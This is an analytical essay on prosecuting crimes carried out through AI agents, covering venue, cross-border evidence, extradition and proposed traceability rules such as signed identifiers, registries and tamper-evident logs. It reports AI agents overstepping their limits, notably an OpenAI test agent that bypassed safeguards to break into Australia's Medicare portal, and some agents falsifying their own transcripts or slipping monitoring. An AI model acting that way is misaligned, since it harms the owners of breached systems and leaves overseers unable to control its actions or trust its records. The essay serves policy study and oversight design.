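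Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running the bitcoin mixer Bitcoin Fog from abroad and tried him in Washington. Their main link to the city was an undercover agent who had sent bitcoin through the mixer from an office there. The Rage reported that venue took up most of the appeal hearing in May 2026. Sterlingov's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, argued that the government had "manufactured" venue, according to index.vn's *Bitcoin Fog appeal tests DOJ theory*. In September the D.C. Circuit found that prosecutors had adequately tied Sterlingov's conduct to the district, Law360 reports.

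Ekeland had a point, since the agent could have made the same transactions from Alaska. But Bitcoin Fog accepted customers from anywhere, and Sterlingov had no home in the United States where he could have expected to face a jury. When a crime takes place outside every district, 18 U.S.C. 3238 generally sends the trial to the district where the defendant is arrested or first brought. Officers arrested Sterlingov at the airport in Los Angeles, so his trial would have been there, which would hardly have been fairer to him.

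In the Justice Department's *Bitcoin Fog Operator Convicted*, then-Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco made the much broader claim that any cryptocurrency service that reaches the United States must obey American law. Even if she is right, prosecutors cannot bring every charge in Washington. In *United States of America v. Jin Guanghua* (2025), a case about bank fraud, sanctions evasion and money laundering, the United States District Court for the District of Columbia held that Washington was a proper venue for the conspiracy and sanctions charges but not for the individual laundering charges. Prosecutors can usually bring a conspiracy charge wherever any member took a step to further it, but a charge over a particular transaction needs a closer link between that transaction and the district.

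Avraham Eisenberg had more success than Sterlingov in contesting venue. He made his trades against Mango Markets from Puerto Rico, but prosecutors tried him in Manhattan. The judge vacated his commodities convictions because prosecutors had not proved a sufficient connection between those offences and the district.

In Roman Storm's case, the judge has to decide whether a user's Tornado Cash transactions from a Manhattan flat are enough to try him in New York. This link looks weaker than the one in Bitcoin Fog, where Sterlingov's service itself handled the undercover agent's money. Nobody controlled the Tornado Cash pools, and the user was a customer, not a member of the alleged conspiracy. Prosecutors can answer that serving customers was the purpose of the conspiracy and that the founders kept the website running for them. A trial in New York would also be a burden to Storm, who lives in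 Washington state.

### Servers the operator never chose

Now suppose all the participants are American. An operator in Texas sends an agent to copy records from a hospital in Ohio. The model's host spreads the work across data centres in Virginia and Iowa, and the agent rents a server in Oregon without being told to.

Ohio is the safest choice for a hacking charge. In 2014 the Third Circuit threw out the CFAA conviction of Andrew Auernheimer, who had helped collect about 114,000 iPad users' email addresses from AT&T. He was in Arkansas, his partner was in California, and AT&T's servers were in Texas and Georgia. Prosecutors in New Jersey had relied partly on the roughly 4,500 victims who lived there. The court held that both acts that made up the offence, getting into the computer and obtaining the information, had happened elsewhere.

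A trial in Texas should also be possible, because the operator gave the order there and federal law allows a trial wherever an offence began, continued or ended. Venue in Virginia, Iowa and Oregon is doubtful. Prosecutors would argue that the agent's steps count as the operator's own acts wherever a computer carried them out. The defence would answer that the host's software picked the data centres and could have picked others a second later. In conspiracy cases, the Second Circuit has asked whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen an act in the district. Anyone who uses a cloud service can foresee that some data centre will do the work, but not that it will be in Iowa.

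The Bitcoin Fog ruling helps prosecutors most when an agent deals with the public. If an agent phones pensioners and pretends to be their bank, prosecutors can probably bring a wire fraud charge wherever someone answers, including an office where an investigator is posing as a pensioner. Eisenberg's case suggests that venue can be harder to establish when an agent attacks programs on a blockchain, because copies of the blockchain are all over the world and it has no obvious single location. In those cases, the best choice is probably the district where the operator was.

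Prosecutors who try a case in the wrong district can try it again in a proper one. Timothy Smith, a software engineer in Alabama, took data from a company in Pensacola, Florida, that sold the coordinates of artificial fishing reefs. The company's servers were in Orlando, in a different federal district. Prosecutors tried him in the Pensacola district, and an appeals court vacated his trade secrets conviction because neither he nor the servers had been there. In *Smith v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government could retry him in a proper district. A retrial causes delay, however, and an agent's logs and model version may disappear in the meantime.

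### Asking another country for evidence

In the Spanish case, the hospital's logs are in Australia, the rental records are in Germany, the prompts are in the United States and the man's laptop is in Spain. Investigators traditionally collect such evidence through mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another for it. To get the prompts, an Australian investigator would write a request, which the Attorney-General's Department would send to the US Justice Department. Lawyers there would check it against American law and ask a judge for an order, and the company's records would come back by the same route.

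Requests for evidence under mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect it, are slow. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer them. A Council of Europe committee found in 2014 that requests about cybercrime commonly took six to 24 months. Both figures are old, and response times may have improved. Delays add up when each reply leads to another country. If an operator routed an agent through hosts in three countries and each request took ten months, investigators would need 30 months to get the last host's records. American prosecutors can ask a court to suspend the limitation period for up to three years while they wait, but that does not stop a host from deleting its logs.

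Police can have data abroad preserved faster than they can obtain it. Under the Budapest Convention, they can ask a contact point in another member state, available day and night, to have data preserved for at least 60 days. Once a formal request for the data arrives, the data must stay preserved until the state decides on the request. But police can only do this for hosts they already know about, and in a chain of three hosts they know only the first.

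### Going directly to the company

Several newer arrangements let police skip the foreign government and send an order directly to the company that has the data. The American arrangement grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, which the Second Circuit held in 2016 were beyond the reach of an American warrant. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data they control wherever they store it. The act also allows the United States to make agreements with other countries that let each country's police send orders directly to the other's companies.

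The US data-access agreement with the UK took effect in October 2022, and the one with Australia in January 2024. In the first two years of the British agreement, UK authorities sent more than 20,000 requests to American companies, while American authorities sent 63 to British companies, a difference that reflects how much of the world's evidence American companies hold.

Under its agreement with the United States, Australia could probably order the American company to produce the Spanish man's prompts, and might have them within days. The orders are limited to serious crimes and may not target anyone in the United States or any American, including an American corporation. If the suspect were the company itself, because its own test agent had broken into the hospital, Australian police would have to request the evidence through mutual legal assistance.

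The European Union's e-evidence rules have applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. A Spanish authority can order a German host to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Prosecutors can order a host to identify a customer when investigating any crime. Orders for content require a judge's approval and are generally limited to offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, though hacking qualifies whatever its maximum sentence. Companies outside the EU that serve European customers must appoint a representative there, and a company that ignores an order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. If all three hosts in the chain were in the EU, investigators could reach the last one in about 30 days instead of 30 months.

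It is less clear that these rules cover the prompts. They apply to communications services, domain name services and services for which storing data is a defining component. A cloud host clearly qualifies. A company that runs a model may keep its customers' conversations for months but could argue that storage is incidental to the service. US law also generally forbids American companies from giving the content of communications to a foreign government without US legal process or a CLOUD Act agreement. The EU and the United States began negotiating such an agreement in 2019 and do not appear to have concluded it.

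The second protocol to the Budapest Convention would let a wider group of countries request customers' names and addresses directly from foreign service providers, which would have 30 days to answer. It opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to take effect. Three years later, only Serbia and Japan had ratified it.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime would go further by having states help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Some 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, though the United States did not. It stays open for signature until the end of 2026 and appears to be well short of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. Human rights groups object that some governments punish criticism or same-sex relationships with four years in prison and could ask for evidence in such cases. The convention's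 defenders answer that a state may refuse these requests.

A treaty alone is seldom enough to get evidence from abroad. When Chinese companies resold access to Claude, the records naming their customers were in China. The United States has had a mutual legal assistance agreement with China since 2000, so investigators can formally request such records, but getting an answer is difficult.

### The OpenAI agent in Australia

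In June 2026 an agent whose operator was abroad broke into a computer system in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from emails that the government tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was working on a question about medical spending. In the early morning of 19 June it failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

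OpenAI staff had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past test and training runs. On 10 September they emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. According to the email, the agent had made the server follow instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

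The agency's staff noticed the email the next afternoon, 84 days after the break-in. If a host along the agent's route kept its logs for 90 days, investigators would have had six days left to preserve them, and the agency took four of those days to confirm that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for an incident like this.

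*Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that the government was considering "possible law-enforcement and legislative responses". By then, officials knew of at least four government sites that OpenAI's agents had accessed. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the paper, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking."

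Australia probably had jurisdiction over OpenAI's Medicare breach, because its computer offences apply to conduct abroad if the results occur in Australia, and the Medicare portal is an Australian government system. But the basic hacking offence requires someone who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised, and a researcher who asks a question about medical spending has neither that intent nor that knowledge. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. At a press conference on 10 November, a reporter asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

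That day the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One asks officials to consider an offence for companies that develop a model that engages in harmful conduct and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Another asks them to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that Albanese also promised a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and that the government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

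A failure-to-prevent offence would avoid the need to prove intent but could make extradition harder. Countries generally extradite a suspect only if the conduct is a serious crime in both the requesting and the surrendering country, a rule known as dual criminality. In 2000 the "Love Bug", an email worm, infected millions of computers worldwide. Investigators traced it to Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, but the Philippines had no law against hacking, so local prosecutors dropped the case and the United States could not have him extradited. An American executive charged under the Australian offence would be similarly protected from extradition unless Congress had created a comparable offence.

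Australia cannot extradite OpenAI itself, but it can put pressure on the company in other ways. It could fine OpenAI's local business, and a large data centre that an OpenAI partner is building in Sydney needs planning approval. The Trump administration already objects to Australian technology laws, and might object more strongly to a prosecution. OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents.

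### The $129 million fraud and extradition from London

Extradition is familiar work when a person runs the fraud, even if they use AI as a disguise. For example, on 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, who had allegedly used AI to imitate the voices and faces of chief executives. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), they told employees about a confidential deal, put them in touch with fake lawyers from well-known firms, and had them wire money to accounts around the world.

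Police arrested Soall in Spain on 17 June, Hazan in Spain on 5 August and Sheetrit in the UK on 7 September. Prosecutors made the indictment public only once all three were in custody, so none of them learned of another's arrest from the press. Each man faces seven counts, including wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). The extradition requests were still pending, including the request for extradition from London covered in Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers*.

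The UK also has a claim to the case. ABC News lists six victims. Five are American and lost about $20.4 million in total, while the sixth, a British financial technology company, lost $11.6 million, the largest single amount. Under the Extradition Act 2003, an English judge must refuse extradition if a substantial part of the defendant's activity took place in the UK and extradition would not be in the interests of justice. The judge considers where most of the harm occurred, where the evidence is and whether a British prosecutor thinks the case belongs in the UK.

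This "forum bar" helped Lauri Love, a British student accused of hacking American agencies including the Federal Reserve and NASA. In 2018 the High Court refused to extradite him, partly because of his close ties to the UK and partly because of the risk that he would kill himself in an American prison. Sheetrit's case looks quite different. ABC News describes him as from Israel and the United Arab Emirates, and the listed losses are a quarter of the total, so the remaining $97 million could count for or against extradition.

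American prosecutors also have to prove venue. None of the five American victims on ABC News' list is in New York, and after Eisenberg's case the defence will surely ask which part of the crime happened in Manhattan. A payment through a New York bank or a call to an employee there might be enough.

Once a suspect arrives, a rule called specialty normally limits the trial to the offences for which the other country surrendered them. If a laptop seized at the arrest contains an agent's logs of 40 more break-ins, prosecutors would need that country's consent to charge those too.

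### When a suspect stays out of reach

Russia and some other countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. The Budapest Convention, which Russia has not joined, partly deals with this by requiring a member that refuses to extradite a national to submit the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting state asks.

Prosecutors often keep the charges sealed and wait for the suspect to travel, as they did with Sterlingov. Sometimes they arrange the trip. In 2000 the FBI invented a security company in Seattle and invited Ivanov and his associate Vasily Gorshkov to job interviews. FBI agents recorded Gorshkov's password as he logged in to his computer in Russia, then used it to copy his files before they had a warrant. An American judge refused to exclude the evidence, partly because the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad. Russia's security service opened a criminal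 case against one of the FBI agents for hacking. Investigators who find a password to a software agent's foreign server would also have to decide whether to use it, and another government may regard their search as a crime.

If prosecutors expect no arrest, they can publish the charges and offer a reward. The United States offered up to $3 million for information leading to the arrest of Evgeniy Bogachev, the alleged leader of GameOver Zeus, who is still free. Even without an arrest, an indictment makes foreign travel risky for the defendant and can support sanctions. The Supreme Court held in *Crosby v. United States* (1993) that federal rules forbid starting a trial without the defendant, but Dutch courts can try a defendant who was properly notified and stayed away.

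Governments can also take the money through civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against property that does not require a convicted defendant. In *United States of America v. 113 Virtual Currency Accounts et al*, the government sought 145 cryptocurrency accounts linked to alleged hacks of exchanges by North Korean operatives, and the judge granted a default judgment ordering their forfeiture.

This approach suits cases where the operator is unknown but investigators can find the agent's wallet. The government still has to show that the money came from a crime, and it may be unable to if an agent drained a lending program without instructions. The depositors would then do better to sue for their money, since a civil claim to stolen or mistakenly transferred property usually does not require proof of a guilty mind.

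### Avoiding two trials for one act

A Spanish conviction would not prevent an American trial. The Fifth Amendment forbids trying someone twice for the same offence, but under *Gamble v. United States* (2019), an offence against another government's law is a different offence. Extradition treaties provide some protection. The UK-US treaty, for example, bars extradition if the requested country has already convicted or acquitted the person of the same offence. English courts also recognise foreign convictions and acquittals, so a defendant tried in New York could object to a second trial in London.

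The Budapest Convention calls for states with competing claims to consult, where appropriate, about the best place for the trial, but it sets no criteria for choosing. Prosecutors usually consider where the suspect is, where most of the harm occurred and which country can get the evidence. In the Spanish case, the suspect is in Spain, which can get the German records quickly, while the hospital is in Australia, which can get the prompts directly. Spain is probably the better place for the trial because no extradition would be needed, and Australia could send it the prompts if the CLOUD Act agreement allows.

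Protection against being prosecuted twice is stronger inside the EU. Once one member state has finally disposed of a case, no other may prosecute the same person for the same acts. In *Van Esbroeck* (2006), Norway had convicted a man of importing drugs, and Belgium then prosecuted him for exporting them. The EU's Court of Justice held that the acts are the same if the facts are inextricably linked, whatever the two countries call the offence.

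Agents will make that test harder to apply. If the man in Spain types one instruction and the agent breaks into hospitals in ten member states, French prosecutors could argue that the intrusions in Lyon and Milan are connected only by the software that carried them out. His lawyers would reply that he chose neither hospital and that his only act was to give the instruction. Their reply is strongest if he left the choice of targets to the agent, and weaker if he read its reports and told it to continue.

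## Writing traceability rules that investigators can use

In the cases described so far, investigators mostly relied on records that someone happened to keep. Files from digital currency services that had closed years earlier helped convict Roman Sterlingov. The session logs of the novice who breached 14 companies survived because a server's owner copied them before cleaning the machine. Legislators could reduce this reliance on luck by requiring companies to create and keep such records.

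Traceability is the ability to connect an agent's act to a person afterwards. Prosecutors need four things from a traceability rule. If an agent copies a hospital's patient records, the hospital's logs should contain an identifier showing which company's service the agent came from. That company should have checked who its customer is and kept a record of what the customer asked for and what the agent did. That record must still exist, unaltered, when investigators ask for it, which may be more than a year later.

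### An identifier on the agent

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues proposed agent identifiers in two 2024 papers, *Visibility into AI Agents* and *IDs for AI Systems*. An identifier would let anyone dealing with an agent know that it was software and look up facts such as who developed it and whether it had caused earlier incidents. Each running instance would have its own identifier, because one model may be doing thousands of unrelated jobs at once.

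The name an agent sends is poor evidence, since any program can send any name. A digital signature is much better. The host uses a secret key to sign each request the agent sends, along with a serial number. The hospital's server checks the signature against a key the host has published, and logs the number. The hospital cannot tell from the number who the customer is, but the host can look up the account and session. Car number plates work similarly, because a witness can write one down without learning the owner's name.

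Hosts should be required to sign agents' traffic, because there are far fewer hosts than operators and the traffic passes through their networks. They should sign it where it leaves the network, because an agent that handled the key could leave the signature out or copy the key.

A criminal can avoid agent identifiers by running the agent on a hijacked server or by having it operate an ordinary browser as a person would. Websites could refuse unsigned agents, but they cannot reliably tell an agent in a browser from a human. Identifiers would therefore help most with crimes that an agent commits without being instructed to, where the operator is not trying to hide. When Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion in July 2026, its staff could not say whose agents were responsible. Services Australia learned who had broken into its Medicare portal from an email 84 days later. With signed requests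 in their logs, both could have identified OpenAI sooner. However, an agent that finds an unmonitored way out of a test network would also avoid having its requests signed.

### Registries

A registry connects identifiers to the companies behind them. On 21 July, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, which would create a registry for "trusted AI agents" at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The bill is mainly about shopping and competition. It would let people appoint an agent to use large online platforms for them, and bar the platforms from shutting out agents from rival companies.

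The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner's office published in June, would cover platforms with more than 50 million American customers. A company offering an agent would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a platform's special interface, and the FTC could let the company register by vouching for itself. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or write standards for checking an agent's identity and registration status.

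The registry would do little for the hospital in the example, because few hospitals reach the threshold of 50 million customers. An unregistered agent would lose its right to use the interface, but the bill does not make running one a crime. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser, the obvious way to avoid the registry. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee.

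*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme that would register each AI system and tie it to at least one identified person or company. The paper points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. It argues that organisations should admit only registered agents, and lists participants outside the framework among the scheme's limits.

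Registration would give investigators a name at the start of a case, but the registered person might be innocent, because an employee, a thief or a customer could have given the agent its goal. Blycha and colleagues are mostly concerned with who should pay for harm and who owns what an agent produces, and a registered name helps much more with those questions than with proving a guilty mind.

### A verified person behind the account

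Financial firms have the longest experience with checking customers. Before opening an account, an American bank must collect the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number. It must verify the customer's identity and keep these details for five years after the account closes.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for cloud companies. They would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training large AI models that could help with hacking. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. Covering only foreign customers was a weakness, because a company has to ask all its customers who they are to find the foreign ones, and a criminal can falsely claim to live in the United States.

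It would be better to base identity checks on what the customer does. Someone who runs an agent unsupervised for hours, with access to other people's computers, could reasonably have to prove their identity first, while someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe would not need to. The company that sells the access should be responsible for the check, whether it runs the model or rents out the server.

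Offenders can get past such checks with a stolen account, as the hacktivist who used other people's API keys did, or with a company that exists only on paper. American companies no longer have to tell the Treasury who owns them, because its bureau FinCEN suspended that duty in March 2025 and made the change final in August 2026. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia sued over the change on 27 October 2026. If the states lose, a host that checks only a company's registration may learn nothing about its owners, so it should also verify an individual responsible for the account.

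Resellers are another gap, which a rule borrowed from finance could partly close. Under the travel rule, a bank or exchange that sends $3,000 or more for a customer must pass the customer's name and address to the next institution. Resellers of AI access could similarly be required to attach a reference to a verified customer to each request they forward. The host could then give investigators the reseller's name and the customer reference without knowing who the customer is. Companies that secretly forward requests, as Anthropic accused Moonshot AI and DeepSeek of doing, would ignore the rule, but the host could still refuse to serve them once it noticed.

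Software can easily avoid the travel rule's threshold. An agent could move $60,000 in 21 transfers of about $2,900. Splitting transfers is a crime only for someone who does it to evade the rule, and an agent's operator may not know about it. Halvorsen (2026) reported in November, in *FinCEN and Fed drop $250 crypto Travel Rule proposal*, that FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had withdrawn a 2020 proposal to lower the threshold for cross-border crypto transfers to $250. Under that threshold, the same agent would have needed 250 transfers of $240, which a program can make far more easily than a person can. The EU has had no minimum for crypto transfers since the end of 2024, so splitting them doesn't avoid the rule there, but the rule covers every small payment.

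### The withdrawn mixer rule

In 2023 FinCEN proposed to go further and require reports about customers who had broken no rule. The proposal would have designated all mixing with a foreign connection a "primary money laundering concern", which lets the Treasury impose special measures on American financial institutions under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act. According to *Treasury Just Chose Crypto Privacy Over Surveillance* (Daodu, 2026), banks and exchanges would have had to report mixing linked to foreign jurisdictions, including the wallet addresses, transaction identifiers and IP addresses involved, and keep records of the customers' identities.

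Reports from exchanges could help investigators. Suppose 100 people withdraw money from a mixer through exchanges that report, and ten of them work for a thief. The reports would give investigators all 100 names. If a second clue fits all ten and only 1% of innocent people, applying it would leave the ten and, on average, 0.9 innocent people. But the government would also have received the names and network addresses of 90 innocent people.

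The proposed definition of mixing was also very broad. It included splitting a payment into a series of transactions, using an address only once and swapping one cryptocurrency for another. An agent that splits a payment across several blockchains to save on fees could do all three. Exchanges would probably have reported many such payments to protect themselves, and investigators would have had to search through them.

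On 5 October 2026 FinCEN (2026) withdrew the proposal, citing the comments it had received, the Trump administration's "deregulatory agenda" and its aim of making digital asset rules "fit-for-purpose". At the same time it dropped another proposal on transfers to wallets that customers control themselves. According to Daodu, the notice on mixing also cited a 2025 report by a presidential working group that emphasised lawful users' right to transact privately. FinCEN warned that it could still use section 311 against particular foreign mixers.

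Investigators lose less from the withdrawal than the proposal's goals suggest. Exchanges still have to identify their customers and report suspicious activity, and an investigator who has traced stolen money to a particular exchange can subpoena the customer's name. The rule would have helped mainly when investigators did not know which exchange to ask.

### A record of what the agent did

The EU has the most detailed law on AI records. Article 12 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically over their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes for these logs: spotting risks and major changes to the system, monitoring it after sale, and monitoring its operation. Criminal investigation is not among them, though police could still ask for the logs.

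The software vendor Flux Point Studios explains that Article 19 requires providers (roughly, developers) to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers (roughly, operators).

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

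Even then, the logging duties will not cover most of the agents discussed here. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone category covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that sorts job applications is covered, but a general coding agent does not become high-risk just because it could break into a hospital's systems. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on sale, so it would not have required OpenAI to log the test runs that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

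The logs may also lack the evidence a prosecutor needs most, a record of what people told the agent to do. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs cover inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls, but miss failures in how people delegate and supervise work. In the earlier example, where the sales manager told the agent to fetch last year's records as well, a log of the agent's commands would show two similar downloads. Only a record of the manager's message would show that the manager ordered the second one. For most systems, Article 12 does not require logs to name anyone. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where logs must identify the people who checked the results.

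To be useful to an investigator, each log entry should contain the agent's identifier, the time, the command and its result. The log should also contain the instruction that started the job, every human approval and any change to the agent's safeguards. The host can record all of this when the agent runs on the host's machines. When the agent runs on the operator's own computer, the model's host sees the model's requests but may not see everything the computer did with them.

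Warner's draft would require agents to keep real-time records of their actions, except for records that the user has told the agent to delete. A criminal would give that instruction before starting, so investigators would have no records to use. The exception protects honest users' privacy, and a small change could preserve most of that protection. The host could hide a deleted record from everyone, including its own staff, but keep a sealed copy for a fixed period in case a court orders its release.

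### Keeping the record safe

A log is weak evidence if the suspect could have edited it. One safeguard is to chain the entries by having the logging software include in each one a hash value of the entry before it. Anyone who alters an earlier entry changes its hash value, so it no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry. To repair the mismatch, they would have to rewrite every later entry.

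A company that controls the whole log could alter it and recompute the hash chain without being detected. To prevent this, the host could send the latest hash value to an independent body every day. The value reveals nothing useful about customers, but it fixes the log's contents at that date. Investigators who suspect the company itself can recompute the chain and compare it with the deposited values. This would have been useful in the OpenAI case, where the company chose and supplied the transcripts that outside investigators examined, but the values would have had to cover every run to reveal any that were missing.

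Chaining log entries preserves false ones along with true ones. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts, and a chain would have preserved those falsehoods. The software that carries out the agent's commands should therefore write the log, in a place where the agent has no permission to write. An offender with full control of the machine can still stop the logging, and a gap in the chain would show that something was missing but not what it was.

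### How long to keep it

Suppose an agent breaks into the hospital on day 0 and finishes within hours. The hospital discovers the intrusion on day 95, a realistic delay given how long the Medicare break-in went unnoticed. The agent's host is abroad, and the formal request for its records takes 300 days, so the host does not have to hand anything over until day 395. The table shows what is left of the host's logs.

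| Host keeps logs for | On discovery, day 95 | On day 395, without a preservation request | On day 395, with one sent on day 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Nothing, deleted 65 days earlier | Nothing | Nothing |
| 90 days | Nothing, deleted 5 days earlier | Nothing | Nothing |
| 180 days | Everything | Nothing, deleted on day 180 | Everything |

Investigators need both a long enough retention period and a preservation request. With the two shorter periods, the logs are gone by day 95. Without a preservation request, even a log kept for 180 days is deleted 215 days before the foreign request succeeds, so the host would have to keep everything for at least 395 days.

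The bottom right cell assumes that the formal request arrives by day 155, before the Budapest Convention's 60 days of guaranteed preservation run out.

If an intrusion lasts many days, a short retention period destroys the most valuable part of the log first. Suppose an agent stays in a hospital's systems for two weeks, the first log entry contains the operator's original instruction, and the host keeps logs for 90 days. On day 95, the entries from the first five days are gone, including that instruction, and the rest survive.

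A chain of hosts makes matters worse, because investigators learn of the second host only from the first one's records. If each request takes 300 days, they find host number n on day

95 + 300 × (n − 1).

Investigators reach the second host on day 395 and the third on day 695, so the AI Act's six-month log retention period would be far too short for both. Faster requests would solve the problem better than longer retention. Under the EU's e-evidence rules, which set a ten-day deadline, investigators would reach the third host on day 115, when a 180-day log would still be intact.

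Where faster requests are not available, hosts could keep different records for different periods. They could keep a small account record, containing the customer's identity, payment details, session times and the address the session came from, for two years, which is long enough to trace a chain of three hosts. They could keep prompts and tool calls for six months. By the time investigators reached the second and third hosts, the prompts and tool calls would be gone, but the account records would still identify the operator, whose laptop may have a copy of the session.

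### Privacy

People tell agents about their illnesses, debts and divorces, and a rule that requires companies to store all of it gives hackers a better target and tempts governments to misuse the data. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down on privacy grounds a law that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years, even though the law did not cover their content. In 2020 the same court allowed laws that require companies to keep the identities of all users and, for a limited period and to fight serious crime, the IP addresses that connections come from.

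Under these rulings, a duty to keep the small account record is easier to defend than a duty to keep prompts. A duty to keep the content of every conversation would probably fail in the EU. A narrower duty that leaves out ordinary chats has a better chance. It would cover only agents that run without supervision and act on other people's systems, and it would require keeping only the instruction that started the job and the commands sent to outside systems.

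Access to records also needs limits. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. Hotels still had to keep the registers. A traceability rule could similarly require hosts to keep records but release them only after legal process.

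### Cost to small developers

Storing logs is the cheapest part of complying with a traceability rule. If a small host runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and each produces a 5-megabyte log, it generates 50 gigabytes a day, or 9,000 gigabytes over 180 days. At five cents per gigabyte a month, storing that much costs $450 a month. Checking identities, securing the logs and answering police requests would cost much more, and a start-up has fewer customers than Google to spread the cost over.

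The burden of a traceability rule depends largely on who must follow it. Warner's draft treats people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a covered platform's interface. Placing the duties on hosts would spare both hobbyists and developers who publish an agent without running it for anyone. A small company that sells access to someone else's model could rely on that model's host for the logs and pay only to check its own customers.

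### Models that anyone can download

Registries and log-keeping duties do not reach a model running on a criminal's own computer. Blycha and colleagues worry about unregistered agents that can copy themselves. Such agents would not need that computer for long. Strict rules might also push careful offenders from commercial models towards downloaded ones.

A criminal who uses a downloaded model still has to reach the victim. They may rent a server to hide behind, and they usually want to turn stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. If customer checks apply to server rental and exchanges, they work the same way whatever model the criminal uses. Commercial models also attract careless offenders, such as the novice who breached 14 companies. He had stolen his copy of Claude from a software developer, so a customer check would have identified the developer instead of him, but the logs would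 still have recorded his requests.

### Identifiers that thieves can steal

A stolen identifier can mislead investigators. Suppose police trace 100 break-ins by software agents through the agents' identifiers. In 40 of them, nobody told the agent to break in, and the identifier leads to the right operator. In the other 60, a criminal instructed the agent, and in 45 of those the criminal used a stolen identifier. The identifiers therefore lead to the right operator in 55 cases and to a theft victim in 45. Police who treated every match as an identification would search the homes of 45 innocent people.

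Hosts can reduce this risk by issuing keys that expire within hours and cancelling any that a customer reports stolen. More importantly, no statute should allow a jury to presume that the registered operator was running the agent. British traffic law offers a milder alternative. When a camera photographs a speeding car, the police can require its registered keeper to say who was driving, and refusing is an offence. A similar law could require a company registered as an agent's operator to say which employee or customer was using it at the time. In the United States, the privilege against self-incrimination would probably limit such a duty to corporations.

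### Which duties to impose first

The duty to keep logs for six months seems the best value. It is cheap and helps in both instructed and uninstructed cases, and the retention example shows that common periods such as 30 or 90 days can leave investigators nothing to preserve. The duty should also cover companies' own test agents, which the AI Act mostly leaves out. Keeping account records for two years costs even less and intrudes less on privacy.

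Signed identifiers come next, starting with the developers that test powerful agents on their own networks. These companies are few and already have the technical staff, and their agents caused the intrusions whose victims could not tell whom to contact. Customer checks for unsupervised agents are also worthwhile, but they will inconvenience many honest people and stop few skilled criminals, so legislators should limit them to agents that can act on outside systems.

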